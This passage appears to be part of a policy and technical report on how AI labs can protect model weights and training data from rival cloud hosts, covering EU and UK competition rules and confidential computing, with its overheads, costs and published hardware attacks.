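The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) extended the ban on using sellers' data to all gatekeepers, which are companies that the Commission has designated as controlling an important platform. The first gatekeepers, including Amazon because of its marketplace, had to comply by March 2024. The EU's ban will therefore outlast Amazon's commitments, whereas the UK's will lapse in 2028 unless the CMA replaces it.

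Article 6(2) prohibits a gatekeeper from using certain non-public data to compete with its business users, meaning companies that use the platform to serve their own customers. The ban covers data that these companies or their customers provide or generate by using the platform, and anything the gatekeeper can infer from their commercial activity there, including aggregate figures. Unlike the UK commitments, Article 6(2) doesn't list forbidden decisions, so any competing use could count.

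The Commission can designate a cloud computing provider as a gatekeeper. Article 6(2) doesn't mention cloud computing by name, but the DMA's preamble extends the article's ban to data that business users provide or generate when they use a gatekeeper's cloud or its store for cloud software. The preamble allows gatekeepers to use aggregate data for supporting services such as analytics.

No court has applied this wording to an AI lab, so the answers in the table are estimates based on the text.

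| What a host might know | Would Article 6(2) cover it? |
|---|---|
| Weights, code and customers' prompts | Yes, because the lab or its customers provide them |
| Number of machines used, hours and bills | Probably, because the lab generates these records by using the service |
| Telemetry on a training run | Probably, though the host might argue that the data comes from its own equipment |
| Sales of the lab's model in the host's catalog | Very probably, because the preamble covers stores for cloud software |
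| Plans the lab described while negotiating for capacity | Doubtful, because the lab was not yet using the service |
| Technology handed over under an investment or licensing deal | Probably not, because it didn't come from use of the cloud |

The article would therefore be most useful for protecting usage data and telemetry, which contracts often leave unprotected. It gives companies that disclose their plans while asking for access less protection than the EU's telecom rule does.

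The DMA's geographic scope could limit its use further. It applies to services that gatekeepers offer to business users established in the EU or to end users there. If Anthropic's American parent company signs the contract for a training cluster in the United States, the Commission might have no power over what the host learns from that cluster, even though Anthropic sells Claude to Europeans. A host could also argue that a lab training an unreleased model isn't yet serving anyone with it.

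### The cloud designations

On December 8, 2026, the European Commission designated the first gatekeepers for cloud computing: Amazon for Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft for Azure. It had begun investigating them just over a year earlier. According to the Commission's *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act*, they are the two largest cloud providers in the EU and have led the market for nearly two decades. The Commission also found that businesses depend heavily on them and can't easily switch, and that their investments in AI strengthen their position.

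Neither Amazon's nor Microsoft's cloud service met the numerical thresholds in the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which include 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. The European Commission can still designate a company as a gatekeeper after an investigation, using factors such as its size, its customers' switching costs and its links to other businesses. The Commission's *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026) lists the companies' AI tools and partnerships among the reasons for its preliminary position and describes them as a decisive factor in customers' choice of cloud.

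Amazon and Microsoft have six months to comply, until early June 2027. Under the DMA, a gatekeeper must be able to demonstrate that it complies and must publish a summary of how it does so. That would help a tenant, who usually can't see the records that would prove misuse. A gatekeeper also must not prevent its business users from complaining to public authorities, but this rule doesn't clearly stop a host from declining to renew a contract after a complaint.

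*Amazon and Microsoft ordered to comply with EU’s Big Tech gatekeeper rules* (Foo, 2026) reports that Amazon will challenge the decision in court and that Microsoft criticized the Commission for ignoring Google Cloud's growing power. A gatekeeper's duties still apply during a challenge unless the court suspends them.

Microsoft's complaint is important for AI labs because Google is both a major host for Anthropic and a direct competitor. Google is already a gatekeeper for search and several other services, but not for Google Cloud. Article 6(2) applies separately to each designated service, so it doesn't protect Google Cloud's tenants.

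The Commission is also studying whether the DMA's existing duties suit cloud computing. The DMA's drafters designed many of them for consumer platforms such as app stores and search engines. The Commission planned to take 18 months, according to Slaughter and May's *CMA announces actions on business software and cloud services*, so the investigation should finish around May 2027. A general review of the DMA found that it doesn't need revising for now and left cloud computing to the separate investigations, according to Slaughter and May's *Digital Markets Act cloud services and AI in focus*.

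### The UK's voluntary approach

The UK's early findings went further than the EU's, but the UK has imposed less on the companies. In July 2025 the CMA concluded a study of the cloud market, begun in 2023, which found that Amazon and Microsoft had significant market power, each with up to 40 percent of UK spending on cloud services. The CMA's *Cloud services market investigation* recommends considering whether to give both companies "strategic market status", the UK's rough equivalent of the EU's gatekeeper status.

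The CMA's board decided in March 2026 not to open those investigations for the time being. Instead, Amazon and Microsoft agreed to cut the fees they charge customers for moving data out of their clouds and to make their services work better with competitors' products. Both waive these fees for at least 180 days when a UK customer switches, according to the CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026). In *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions*, Macfarlanes calls the decision a surprise and asks whether the CMA is making enough use of its new powers. Tech Policy Press points out in *UK cloud regulator opts for voluntary commitments, launches Microsoft investigation* that the companies' promises aren't binding.

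By October, the CMA had concluded that the companies could do more to improve customers' choice. It also proposed giving Microsoft strategic market status for its business software but not for Azure, according to the CMA's *Business software and cloud services* (2026). In November it asked cloud developers for evidence on Kubernetes, a program for running software across many machines, and on the tools that control access to cloud systems.

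The UK's cloud measures are about switching and don't restrict what a host may learn from its customers. Lower exit fees could help a lab that wants to leave a host it no longer trusts, but finding enough chips elsewhere would usually be a much bigger obstacle. UK law allows the CMA to stop a company with strategic market status from using data unfairly, so it could write a rule like Article 6(2) if it gave that status to AWS or Azure.

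| Host | EU status of its cloud, December 2026 | UK status of its cloud, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Gatekeeper; must comply by June 2027 | Voluntary steps on fees and switching |
| Microsoft | Gatekeeper; must comply by June 2027 | Voluntary steps; proposed status covers business software only |
| Google | Not designated | No special status |
| SpaceX | Not designated | No special status |

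### Do such rules do more harm than good?

Critics of data rules argue that a platform's own products are good for customers. Amazon's own-brand goods have to compete on price with products already on the site, and sales data reduces the risk of launching something nobody wants. If a law stops Amazon from using that data, it may launch fewer cheap alternatives. *Should platforms be allowed to sell on their own marketplaces?* (Hagiu, Teh and Wright, 2022) gives this view some formal support. In its economic model, banning a platform from selling in its own store often leaves consumers worse off, because the platform's products hold down other sellers' prices.

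But their model supports a narrower rule on data. In the model, preventing a platform from copying sellers and favoring itself generally worked better than banning its products. Article 6(2) lets Amazon launch any product, provided it takes the same risks as other retailers.

Amazon's comparison with supermarkets is also weaker than it looks. A supermarket usually buys the goods on its shelves and loses money if they don't sell, so it takes the risk behind its own sales data. On Amazon's marketplace, the independent seller buys the stock and bears any loss, but Amazon still gets the data.

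In *Competing with complementors*, Zhu and Liu (2018) studied what happened when Amazon began selling products that independent sellers already offered. They found that Amazon tended to choose successful products, and that its entry lowered shipping costs and increased demand but discouraged the affected sellers from expanding on the site. The study doesn't show whether Amazon chose those products using private data or public bestseller lists.

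AI involves a similar trade-off. A cloud company can use its sales records to build a cheaper model that its customers want. But a lab that expects this has a reason to keep its newest model off the company's platform, which would hurt customers.

Other critics doubt that anyone can enforce a ban on using data that a company is allowed to hold, because employees can remember what they read and give other reasons for their decisions. Amazon had an internal ban before 2020, and its staff reportedly got around it.

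The commitments partly answer this objection by requiring checks on access. The UK version obliges Amazon to audit who opens sellers' data, and the trustee can inspect the software that sets prices and orders stock. Checking whether a pricing program uses sellers' data is much easier than finding out what influenced a manager. Amazon uses automated tools for many of its retail decisions, so these checks probably catch more there than they would in a business where people make most of the decisions.

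### What the rules would do for an AI tenant

If a host builds its own models, how easily an inspector could detect misuse would depend on the kind of misuse. If the host trained a model on customers' prompts or on the answers of a tenant's model, its training datasets would probably contain them, and an inspector with a trustee's powers could search for them. If the host borrowed a training method, the inspector would have far less to find. Article 6(2) would forbid both kinds of misuse but, like the telecom rules, wouldn't change who at the host can see the information.

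Under the DMA, the Commission can fine a gatekeeper up to 10 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, or about $64 billion for Amazon based on its 2024 sales of $638 billion. The first two fines, in April 2025, were much smaller, at €500 million for Apple and €200 million for Meta, and neither concerned the use of rivals' data.

Regulators are slow, however. Nearly four years passed between the opening of the Amazon data case and the deadline for its remedy. The DMA avoids much of that delay because the Commission no longer has to prove dominance and harm in each case. But the DMA's data rule will not yet apply to AWS in early 2027, so it could not prevent a training method from leaking there at that time.

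SpaceX would be difficult to bring under the DMA. It easily meets the financial test, which a company can pass with a market value of €75 billion, but it rents computers to only a handful of labs, far below the threshold of 10,000 business users. The Commission could investigate it anyway, as it did AWS and Azure. To designate it, the Commission would have to find that SpaceX's hosting business is an important gateway between companies and their customers and has, or will soon have, an entrenched position. SpaceX only began hosting on this scale in 2026.

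SpaceX could also dispute whether it provides cloud computing. EU law defines a cloud service as access to a scalable and elastic pool of shareable computing resources. Anthropic took all the capacity at the first Colossus site for a term of years, which is more like leasing a building than sharing a pool of resources.

The UK's financial threshold is £25 billion of worldwide turnover or £1 billion in the UK. SpaceX had about $14.6 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026, so it would pass the worldwide test at that rate. But the CMA would also have to find that SpaceX has substantial and entrenched market power in a digital activity linked to the UK.

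That leaves general competition law, under which Anthropic would have to show that SpaceX is dominant in some market. Anthropic's contracts with Google, Amazon, Microsoft and several smaller suppliers would be strong evidence against that claim.

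## How does confidential computing keep a host from reading a tenant's data?

Confidential computing is meant to prevent a host from reading its tenant's data. The tenant's work runs inside protected areas of the chips, so the host should see only encrypted data, even while a model is training. Contracts, information barriers, telecom rules and competition law instead try to stop a host from using data it can still read.

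### The gap in ordinary encryption

Encrypting files and network traffic doesn't protect data during computation, because a processor ordinarily can't compute on encrypted numbers. Multiplying a weight of 0.37 by an input of 2 should give 0.74, but multiplying the encrypted form of 0.37 by 2 gives nonsense. The machine therefore has to decrypt the data before working on it, and readable copies stay in memory for as long as the job lasts, which could be months for a large training run.

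Without confidential computing, whoever controls a machine can access the memory holding a tenant's data. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, a blog post by elsiejang1, lists the software that can read it: the operating system, the cloud company's administrative tools, and the hypervisor, which divides one physical machine into several virtual ones.

Homomorphic encryption is a way to compute on data without decrypting it. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs, judged it too immature for the scale and speed of AI inference. Confidential computing instead lets the processor decrypt the data, but only in a place the operator isn't meant to reach.

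### Inside a trusted execution environment

Confidential computing runs the tenant's work inside a trusted execution environment, or TEE. On recent Intel and AMD server processors, a TEE usually holds an entire virtual machine, with its own operating system and programs. The TEE relies on isolation, encrypted memory and keys that stay inside the chip.

A hypervisor can normally read the memory of every virtual machine it runs, but the processor isolates a trusted execution environment (TEE) so that the hypervisor can't read it. The hardware also switches off the debugging tools that would otherwise let an operator pause a program and look at its contents.

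Memory encryption protects data when it leaves the processor for the separate memory chips. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) explains that each protected virtual machine gets its own temporary key, and circuits in the processor encrypt everything on the way out and decrypt it on the way back. Someone who copies the memory from outside gets unreadable data.

Nvidia burns a different secret key into each of its recent data-center GPUs during manufacture, which permanently identifies the GPU. Only a security unit inside the GPU can use the key, so the host doesn't have it even though it owns the GPU. The key lets the GPU sign a description of itself, and a tenant can check that the signature traces back to Nvidia.

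Gu and colleagues at IBM and Ohio State University tested part of this on Nvidia's H100. From the host's side, they tried to read the GPU's 16 megabytes of control settings, four bytes at a time. With protection off, 7.94 percent of the positions returned a value. With protection on, only 1,042 positions (0.02 percent) did, and almost all the rest returned zero. The researchers couldn't tell what the positions that were still readable do, because Nvidia doesn't document them.

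### One training job, step by step

Suppose a lab trains a model on a rival's machines with all of these protections switched on. Pattern Labs and Anthropic published a key-release design for inference, and the steps below apply it to training.

1. The lab writes a small starting program and records its fingerprint, a short code computed from the program's contents that changes if anyone alters them. It encrypts its training code, data and any existing weights, and copies them to the host's storage. So far the lab has to trust only its own staff and the tools that built the program. The host can read the starting program, so the lab must keep its secrets out of it.

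2. The host's machines load the starting program into a TEE, and the hardware computes the fingerprint of what they loaded. The lab doesn't have to trust the host to load the right program, because a different one would have a different fingerprint. It does have to trust the chip makers, whose hardware takes the measurement and keeps the host out.

3. The hardware produces an attestation, which is signed evidence of what is running. The processor signs the program's fingerprint, and each GPU signs a description of its own firmware (the built-in software that runs the chip) and settings. The starting program also creates a pair of temporary keys. It puts the public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message, into the signed evidence, and keeps the private key, which opens such messages, inside the TEE. Here the lab trusts the chip makers to have kept their signing keys secret.

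4. A key service outside the host's control compares the attestation with the values the lab expects. The lab has the fingerprint of its own program from the first step. For the GPU's firmware it relies on reference values that Nvidia publishes, and it asks another Nvidia service whether any of the certificates have been withdrawn. The lab is therefore trusting Nvidia's account of what a healthy GPU looks like.

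5. If everything matches, the key service encrypts the key to the lab's data with the temporary public key and sends it to the TEE. The message crosses the host's network, but only the program in the TEE can open it. The lab has to trust whoever runs the key service.

6. The program decrypts the training code, data and weights inside the TEE, and training begins. The processor and GPUs exchange data over an encrypted connection. The lab now depends on its own software not to write anything secret to a log or an error report outside the TEE.

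7. From time to time the program saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and other training state from which the job can resume after a fault. It encrypts the checkpoint inside the TEE and only then writes it to the host's disks. The host can keep a copy for as long as it likes, so the lab is trusting the encryption, and its own protection of the key, for as long as the weights are worth stealing.

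The temporary keys in the third step prevent a dishonest host from cheating with an old attestation. The host might record a valid attestation from a real TEE and present it later on behalf of its own program. If the key service didn't check that the evidence was fresh, it would accept the signature, but it would encrypt its reply with the public key in that attestation. The host's program couldn't decrypt the reply because it wouldn't have the private key.

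### Where the key service runs

The whole sequence depends on the fourth and fifth steps, because a host that controls the key service can give itself the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider three places to run that service. The most convenient is the cloud company's own key-management product, which often has built-in support for TEEs. But they warn that this choice doesn't guarantee that the host can't read the model, because the cloud company has physical and network access to the product and could bypass the rules about who may decrypt.

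The lab can also run the key service on its own machine or at another provider. The host then has no part in deciding whether to release keys, but the lab has to build a secure service, check attestations correctly and protect a connection over an outside network. Several of Anthropic's hosts are also its competitors, so it would need to choose the other provider with some care.

The third option is to run the key service inside a TEE, where it can generate keys that never leave. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND's two highest security levels effectively require this. It is difficult to build because some TEEs have no permanent storage to keep a key through a restart.

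The paper recommends logging every use of the service, wherever it runs. For the riskiest models, a lab could keep the service offline and connect it only when a job needs to start, so the host could not request the key at any other time.

### Trusting the chip maker

Confidential computing moves the tenant's trust from the host to the companies that design the chips. A tenant using Nvidia's GPUs relies on Nvidia for the design, the identity keys, the signed firmware and the reference values. Outsiders can check only some of this. Gu and colleagues found that most of the relevant components were closed and that public documents left many technical details undefined.

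Confidential computing makes a lab that rents Nvidia machines from SpaceX safer because the lab can rely on Nvidia to protect its data. Nvidia sells chips to nearly every lab and would lose a great deal if it helped one customer spy on another. The lab also has to trust the maker of the main processor, which may be a different company.

Confidential computing adds much less protection when the host designs the chips. Amazon designs both Trainium and the Nitro System beneath its servers, and Google designs its TPUs. If Google signed an attestation for a TPU in its own data center, Anthropic would be relying on Google to confirm that Google couldn't see inside. Like Nitro, such an attestation would protect a tenant better against a curious technician than against a decision by the host's leadership.

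Some AI chips don't support confidential computing, and elsiejang1 reports that Google's TPUs don't yet. A lab can attach such a chip to a TEE on the main processor, so that only the TEE can send it work. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe this approach as "not airtight", because the data crosses to the accelerator unencrypted.

### From one chip to a whole rack

Protecting a single processor is enough for a payroll database, but a large model is trained on thousands of GPUs. Each GPU does part of the work and constantly exchanges results with the others, including the updates they are about to make to the weights. A host that could read those exchanges could learn a lot without opening any TEE. Protection therefore has to cover the processors, the GPUs, and every connection between them.

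Nvidia introduced confidential computing on its GPUs with the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. At first a protected virtual machine could use only one GPU, far too little for a large model. The GPU needed a readable copy of the data in its own memory, so Nvidia put a firewall around most of that memory and encrypted the connection to the main processor.

A later mode for Hopper, Protected PCIe, put eight GPUs and the four switches that connect them into one protected virtual machine. According to Nvidia's announcement, the attestation covered both the GPUs and the switches. But Nvidia left traffic over NVLink, its fast connection between GPUs, unencrypted for speed, so the mode protected a tenant better against the host's software than against someone with access to the wiring.

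The next generation, Blackwell, has circuits that encrypt NVLink traffic at close to full speed, but the software to use them came later. In the developer forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a user reported that NVLink disappeared when eight GPUs ran in protected mode, and was told to wait for a coming release. Another user later confirmed that it worked. Nvidia now lists support for up to eight linked GPUs on its B200 and B300 systems.

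Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, describe a server with eight B200 GPUs that encrypts data passing between the processor and the GPUs, the commands the GPUs receive, and the traffic among the GPUs. The tenant checks two attestations, one from Intel's processor and one from Nvidia's GPUs, and a GPU releases the keys for its connection only after both checks succeed. The researchers, who work at Confidential.ai, assumed the system was secure and measured its speed. Training ran about 10 to 13 percent slower with these protections.

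Nvidia's newest generation, Rubin, extends the protected area to a rack. A Vera Rubin NVL72 combines 72 GPUs with 36 of Nvidia's own Vera processors, and VentureBeat describes it as the first rack-scale system to provide confidential computing across processors, GPUs and NVLink. CRN Asia reports in *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* that Nvidia could do this partly because the Vera processor has its own confidential computing features. The systems were entering volume production in June, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), so most of the machines that labs rent today are older.

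| Nvidia generation and mode | Largest protected unit | Processor-to-GPU connection | GPU-to-GPU connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, single GPU | 1 GPU | Encrypted | None |
| Hopper, Protected PCIe | 8 GPUs and 4 switches | Encrypted | Not encrypted |
| Blackwell, B200 and B300 | 8 GPUs | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Rubin, Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 GPUs and 36 processors | Encrypted | Encrypted |

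A frontier training run on 100,000 GPUs would fill about 1,390 of these racks, and the racks would have to exchange data over the data center's ordinary network, which belongs to the host. The tenant can encrypt that traffic before it leaves each protected area, but encrypting it quickly is harder than encrypting NVLink traffic. Asad and Grunseid did not include this encryption in their measurements.

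Attestation also gets more complicated as the cluster grows. Each rack has to pass its checks before it receives a key, and so does any replacement part. The host's technicians will replace many parts in a run lasting months, so the lab's key service would have to approve new hardware day and night without accepting anything it shouldn't.

On October 21, 2026, Nvidia launched Confidential Bare Metal, which is aimed at labs such as Anthropic. It lets developers of frontier models run sensitive work on dedicated servers owned by cloud companies, according to Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026). Most earlier versions protected virtual machines, but labs with very large contracts often rent whole machines. Nvidia says the new product lets AI labs "operate and verify the environment themselves" and keeps the infrastructure's owner outside the trusted area.

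### What the host can still see and do

Encryption hides the content of a tenant's work but not that work is happening. Asad and Grunseid found that GPUs used as much energy with confidential computing on as with it off, or slightly less when they spent more time waiting for data. A host could therefore still use power readings to estimate the size of a training run, about as well as it could without confidential computing.

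| Information or power | With confidential computing | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Hidden | The key reaches them only inside the TEE |
| Training code and data | Hidden | The lab has to load them after attestation, separately from the starting program |
| Starting program | Usually visible | It shouldn't contain secrets |
| Customers' prompts and answers | Hidden only if customers encrypt them for the TEE | In some services the host decrypts them first |
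| Checkpoints | Contents hidden; size and timing visible | The host stores the encrypted files |
| Size and duration of jobs | Visible | The host knows which machines are busy |
| Power draw | Visible | The machines use about as much energy as before |
| Network traffic | Contents hidden; volume visible | The host runs the network |
| Switching off machines or deleting files | Still possible | Confidential computing protects secrecy, not availability |

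An encrypted file is about as long as the original, so a host could estimate how many weights a model has from the size of its file. If the file for a finished model takes up 4 terabytes and each weight takes two bytes, the model has about 2 trillion weights. A lab can hide this by adding random data to its files, though this takes some extra storage.

The row on prompts matters most when the host resells the model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two arrangements. In the simpler one, the host decrypts a customer's request and passes it to the TEE, so the host can read every conversation. In the stricter one, the customer's own software encrypts the request so that only the TEE can open it. Both protect the weights equally well. Even in the stricter arrangement, a host that bills for the model knows who its customers are and how much they use it.

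According to Gu and colleagues, Nvidia's system is designed to resist an attacker who may control the host's operating system and hypervisor and handle the hardware. That covers a dishonest host quite well, but not sophisticated physical attacks on the inside of a chip. The system also offers no defense against a host that refuses service, because confidential computing isn't meant to keep the machines running. SpaceX could still end its contract with Anthropic or disconnect the power.

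Confidential computing also doesn't protect information that a lab gives away. Encrypted memory makes no difference if Anthropic's engineers explain a training method to a host's support staff, or if a license entitles Microsoft to OpenAI's code. Nvidia also disables detailed timing and performance tools in protected mode to stop them from leaking information. This could make faults harder to diagnose, so engineers may have to describe more of the job to whoever is helping.

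### What AI companies have published

OpenAI made an early public case for this approach in *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (May 2024), which proposed six measures. The first was trusted computing for AI chips. GPUs would prove their identity cryptographically, weights would stay encrypted until they reached the GPU, and only GPUs belonging to authorized parties could decrypt them. The other measures included isolation between tenants, stronger physical security, and audits designed for AI.

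OpenAI called confidential computing for GPUs "nascent" and said its success was far from certain. Nvidia has since built much of what the first proposal described, including protection for the large groups of GPUs that OpenAI's models needed.

OpenAI's proposal on isolation named the infrastructure provider as a source of risk, saying that weights must not be accessible to "unauthorized cloud engineers or datacenter technicians". That wording covers a rogue employee but not necessarily one whose managers have approved the access. Anthropic's definition of an insider later raised the same difficulty. The technical proposal offers stronger protection than the wording suggests. If the lab decides who is authorized, a GPU that decrypts weights only for authorized parties would exclude the host's managers too.

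The June 2025 paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic assumes that the model's owner, the customer and the cloud company don't trust one another. The program in the TEE is a general-purpose loader with no secrets, so all three can read its source code and confirm that it doesn't leak anyone's data.

Reading the source code isn't enough, because whoever compiles it could add something to the program. The paper's main solution is a reproducible build, in which the same source code always produces exactly the same program, so the lab and the host can each compile it and compare the results. This would be especially useful in a managed service, where the host runs the software around the model. The paper also recommends withdrawing an old program's access to the keys when a lab replaces it, since someone may later discover flaws in the old version.

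The AI company Cohere's *Security Model* lists both Cohere and the cloud provider among the parties that a customer doesn't need to trust. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* explains that the customer relies instead on open-source software, the hardware, and an attestation that Intel's verification service checks. Some of the hardware vendor's low-level software is still closed, so the customer can't inspect everything.

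In June 2024 Apple announced Private Cloud Compute, which handles requests from its AI features that are too demanding for a phone or laptop. Apple owns the servers, designs their chips and writes their software, but it set out to prevent its own staff from reading users' requests. The servers have no remote login for administrators, and they delete each request after answering it.

Apple also publishes the software that the servers run and records each version in a public log. Before sending a request, a user's device checks the server's attestation against the log and encrypts the request so that only approved servers can read it. Apple could still write software that copies requests, but it would have to record that software in the log, where outside researchers could find it. Users still have to trust Apple's chips, just as Anthropic would have to trust Google's.

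A host could adopt Apple's idea by publishing the management software that runs beneath its tenants' machines and letting each tenant check that nothing else is running. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes similar systems at Google and Meta and argues that AI labs could also use them to protect model weights. If the weights can be decrypted only inside the protected area, a thief would have to defeat the same protections that keep users' requests private. Nvidia says its GPUs will help expand Apple's service, which until now has been known for running on Apple's own chips.

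According to Nvidia, SpaceX's AI unit works with the computer maker Dell to run its models on customers' premises, and uses confidential computing on Blackwell GPUs to protect the weights there. Anthropic could reasonably ask SpaceX for the same protection at Colossus, although protecting a finished model on a customer's servers is a much smaller job than protecting a training run.

Most of these designs are for inference, although *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes the security of OpenAI's training supercomputers at a time when OpenAI trained on Microsoft's machines. Pattern Labs and Anthropic exclude training and the connections between accelerators from the scope of their paper, and only sketch two ways to protect a model before it is finished. A lab could train the model inside a TEE from the start, or train on ordinary servers with strict security and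 destroy the unencrypted weights afterwards. The second approach would let a rival host read the weights throughout the run.

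## Is confidential computing fit for frontier training on a rival's machines?

Confidential computing is good enough today for running a finished model on a rival's machines if the lab mainly fears the host's staff, but it is not yet a proven way to train a frontier model there. Researchers have measured a moderate slowdown when training on one server, but they haven't measured the slowdown across the thousands of servers that a large run needs. A host willing to tamper with its own hardware can probably defeat the protection on many current processors. Most chips that labs train on also don't offer confidential computing at the necessary scale.

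### Slowdowns on one chip and on many

A protected chip does its arithmetic almost as fast as an unprotected one. It loses time when data leaves the chip, because the sender has to encrypt the data and the receiver has to decrypt it. The overhead therefore depends on how much data the chips exchange.

Inference on one GPU involves little data exchange. Asad and Grunseid ran the same models on Nvidia B200 GPUs with confidential computing on and off, and found that it reduced speed by less than 1 percent on a single GPU. A model with 229 billion weights lost about 1.5 percent of its speed when spread over four GPUs, and about 3 percent over eight. Those figures are for fairly long answers. With answers of 256 tokens (word fragments), the loss on eight GPUs rose to about 14 percent. The GPUs exchange the most data while they process the prompt, and that stage makes up a larger share of the work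 when the answer is short.

They got the low figures only after adapting the software that serves the model. With the standard version, a single GPU produced 34 to 39 percent less output, because protected mode made it wait for the main processor at every step. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026), a study of inference on Nvidia's B300 and RTX Pro 6000 GPUs, also traced the bottleneck to the protected path between the processor and the GPU. In *Confidential AI Solutions*, NVIDIA advertises up to 98 percent of unprotected performance, which fits only the results with adapted software.

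Training on many GPUs is harder, and the first detailed figures were alarming. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, studied a common method in which every GPU holds a full copy of the model and works on different data. After each batch, the GPUs combine their calculated changes to the weights, usually by passing pieces around a ring. With protection on, each GPU has to encrypt or check every piece it sends or receives, which takes 4 × (*n* − 1) operations per exchange among *n* GPUs. The largest model in the study, GPT-2 XL, needed 142 exchanges per training step, so with four GPUs each one had to perform 142 × 4 × 3 = 1,704 operations per step.

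With confidential computing, a training step on four GPUs took 8.68 times as long on average as it did without protection, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2 XL. On eight GPUs, the average was 16 times as long. Sending the data in fewer, larger packages reduced the slowdown for GPT-2 XL on four GPUs to about three times.

These numbers show where the overhead arises, but they are a poor guide to its size today. Nvidia had not yet released the software for protected training on several GPUs, so the researchers imitated the encryption with programs running on the GPUs' ordinary circuits. Blackwell GPUs have dedicated circuits for the encryption. The GPT-2 XL run also processed only one example per GPU in each step, so the GPUs did little useful work between exchanges.

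Asad and Grunseid measured the slowdown in real training on eight B200s in 2026. A training step for a model with 41 billion weights took 15.8 seconds with confidential computing and 13.95 seconds without it, an increase of 13 percent. A second model of similar size but different design slowed by 11 percent. The overhead rose to 24 percent when they trained the first model with 8-bit numbers, which speed up the arithmetic but not the encryption, so encryption takes up more of each step.

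Neither study measured traffic between servers, which a frontier run depends on. Network cards normally copy data directly from one GPU's memory to another's. Asad and Grunseid found that protected mode blocks this direct copying on the system they tested, so the data has to go through the main processors at both ends. They measured the path between processor and GPU as 15 to 19 times slower with protection than without it. This matters little on a single server, because data seldom crosses that path once a job has started.

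Slower traffic between servers could matter in a large run. If a share *f* of each training step goes on waiting for data from other servers, and protection makes that traffic *s* times slower, the step takes 1 + *f* × (*s* − 1) times as long. For example, if the traffic becomes 15 times slower, the run takes 1.7 times as long when servers spend 5 percent of each step waiting, and 1.14 times as long when they spend 1 percent. These shares are invented, and labs can reduce them by exchanging data between servers less often, but the slowdown could easily be several times worse than on one server.

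A new industry standard, TDISP, should eventually let a GPU and a network card exchange protected data directly, but the hardware and software for it were not yet available for the system Asad and Grunseid tested. Until someone publishes a measurement across many servers, 10 to 13 percent is best read as the lower end of the overhead for frontier training on Blackwell.

### What the overhead costs in money

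When a lab rents machines by the month, overhead reduces the capacity it gets for its money. At Anthropic's full rate of $3.1 billion a month at SpaceX, 5 percent overhead costs about $155 million a month. The table applies the B200 measurements to the same bill, assuming all the capacity does one kind of work.

| Work on Nvidia B200s | Extra machine time for the same output | Cost per month |
|---|---|---|
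| Inference, one GPU, adapted software | Under 1 percent | Under $31 million |
| Inference, four or eight GPUs, adapted software | 1.5 to 3 percent | $47 million to $93 million |
| Training, eight GPUs | 10 to 13 percent | $310 million to $403 million |
| Training, eight GPUs, 8-bit numbers | 24 percent | $744 million |
| Inference, one GPU, standard software | 52 to 64 percent | $1.6 billion to $2.0 billion |

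The figure in the last row is larger than the measured loss of 34 to 39 percent because a GPU that produces 39 percent less needs 64 percent more time to do the same work. The slowdown also delays the end of training. If training takes 13 percent longer, a 90-day run would need about 12 extra days, which may matter more to a lab in a close race than the extra rent.

If the protection worked perfectly, it would be worth buying when the chance of theft multiplied by the loss exceeds the cost. Suppose a lab would lose $20 billion, an invented figure, if a host stole its weights and methods. Protecting all the capacity for a year at 12 percent overhead would cost about $4.5 billion, so the protection would be worth buying only if the lab put the yearly chance of theft above 22 percent. At 3 percent overhead, the cost is about $1.1 billion and the threshold is about 6 percent, which is also Habryka's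 estimate of the yearly chance that Amazon, Google or Microsoft would think an attempt worth the risk. Nobody has published an estimate for SpaceX.

On these assumptions, paying to protect all of the capacity is reasonable for inference but doubtful for training. A lab could instead protect only its most secret training run. If that run used a tenth of the capacity, a 12 percent overhead on it would cost about $450 million a year, and the threshold would fall to about 2 percent.

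### Attacks that need physical access

All these calculations depend on the protection working. In autumn 2025, academic researchers published three attacks, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, that broke important guarantees of Intel's and AMD's protected environments.

| Finding | Processors affected | Guarantee that failed | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM and WireTap | Older server processors with DDR4 memory | Secrecy of protected memory, and attestation | Physical access to the server |
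| TEE.fail | Current Intel and AMD server processors with DDR5 memory | Secrecy of protected memory, and attestation | Physical access, and control of the operating system |

TEE.fail matters most for AI because it affects the processors that labs would use now. These include Intel's fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon chips and the Xeon 6, according to Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025). Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed the attack by extending their earlier work on WireTap. SecurityWeek quotes them as saying it "also breaks GPU attestation", because Nvidia's system relies on a protected virtual machine on the main processor.

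The failure of attestation is more serious than the failure of secrecy. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, reports that the researchers forged attestation evidence containing nonsense, which passed verification at Intel's highest level of trust. A host that could do the same might get the lab's key service to release the key to the weights.

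Intel and AMD don't plan to fix the weakness that TEE.fail exploits. Intel said the finding didn't change its position that physical attacks of this type are outside the scope of its protection. AMD took the same view and said it had no plans to provide mitigations, according to The Hacker News (2025). The Hacker News found no evidence at the time that anyone had used TEE.fail outside research. The forum post adds that Intel cannot repair its memory encryption with an update to the processor's internal code. The researchers recommended software changes, but these would probably be expensive. Servers with the affected processors are therefore likely to keep the weakness for as long as data centers use them.

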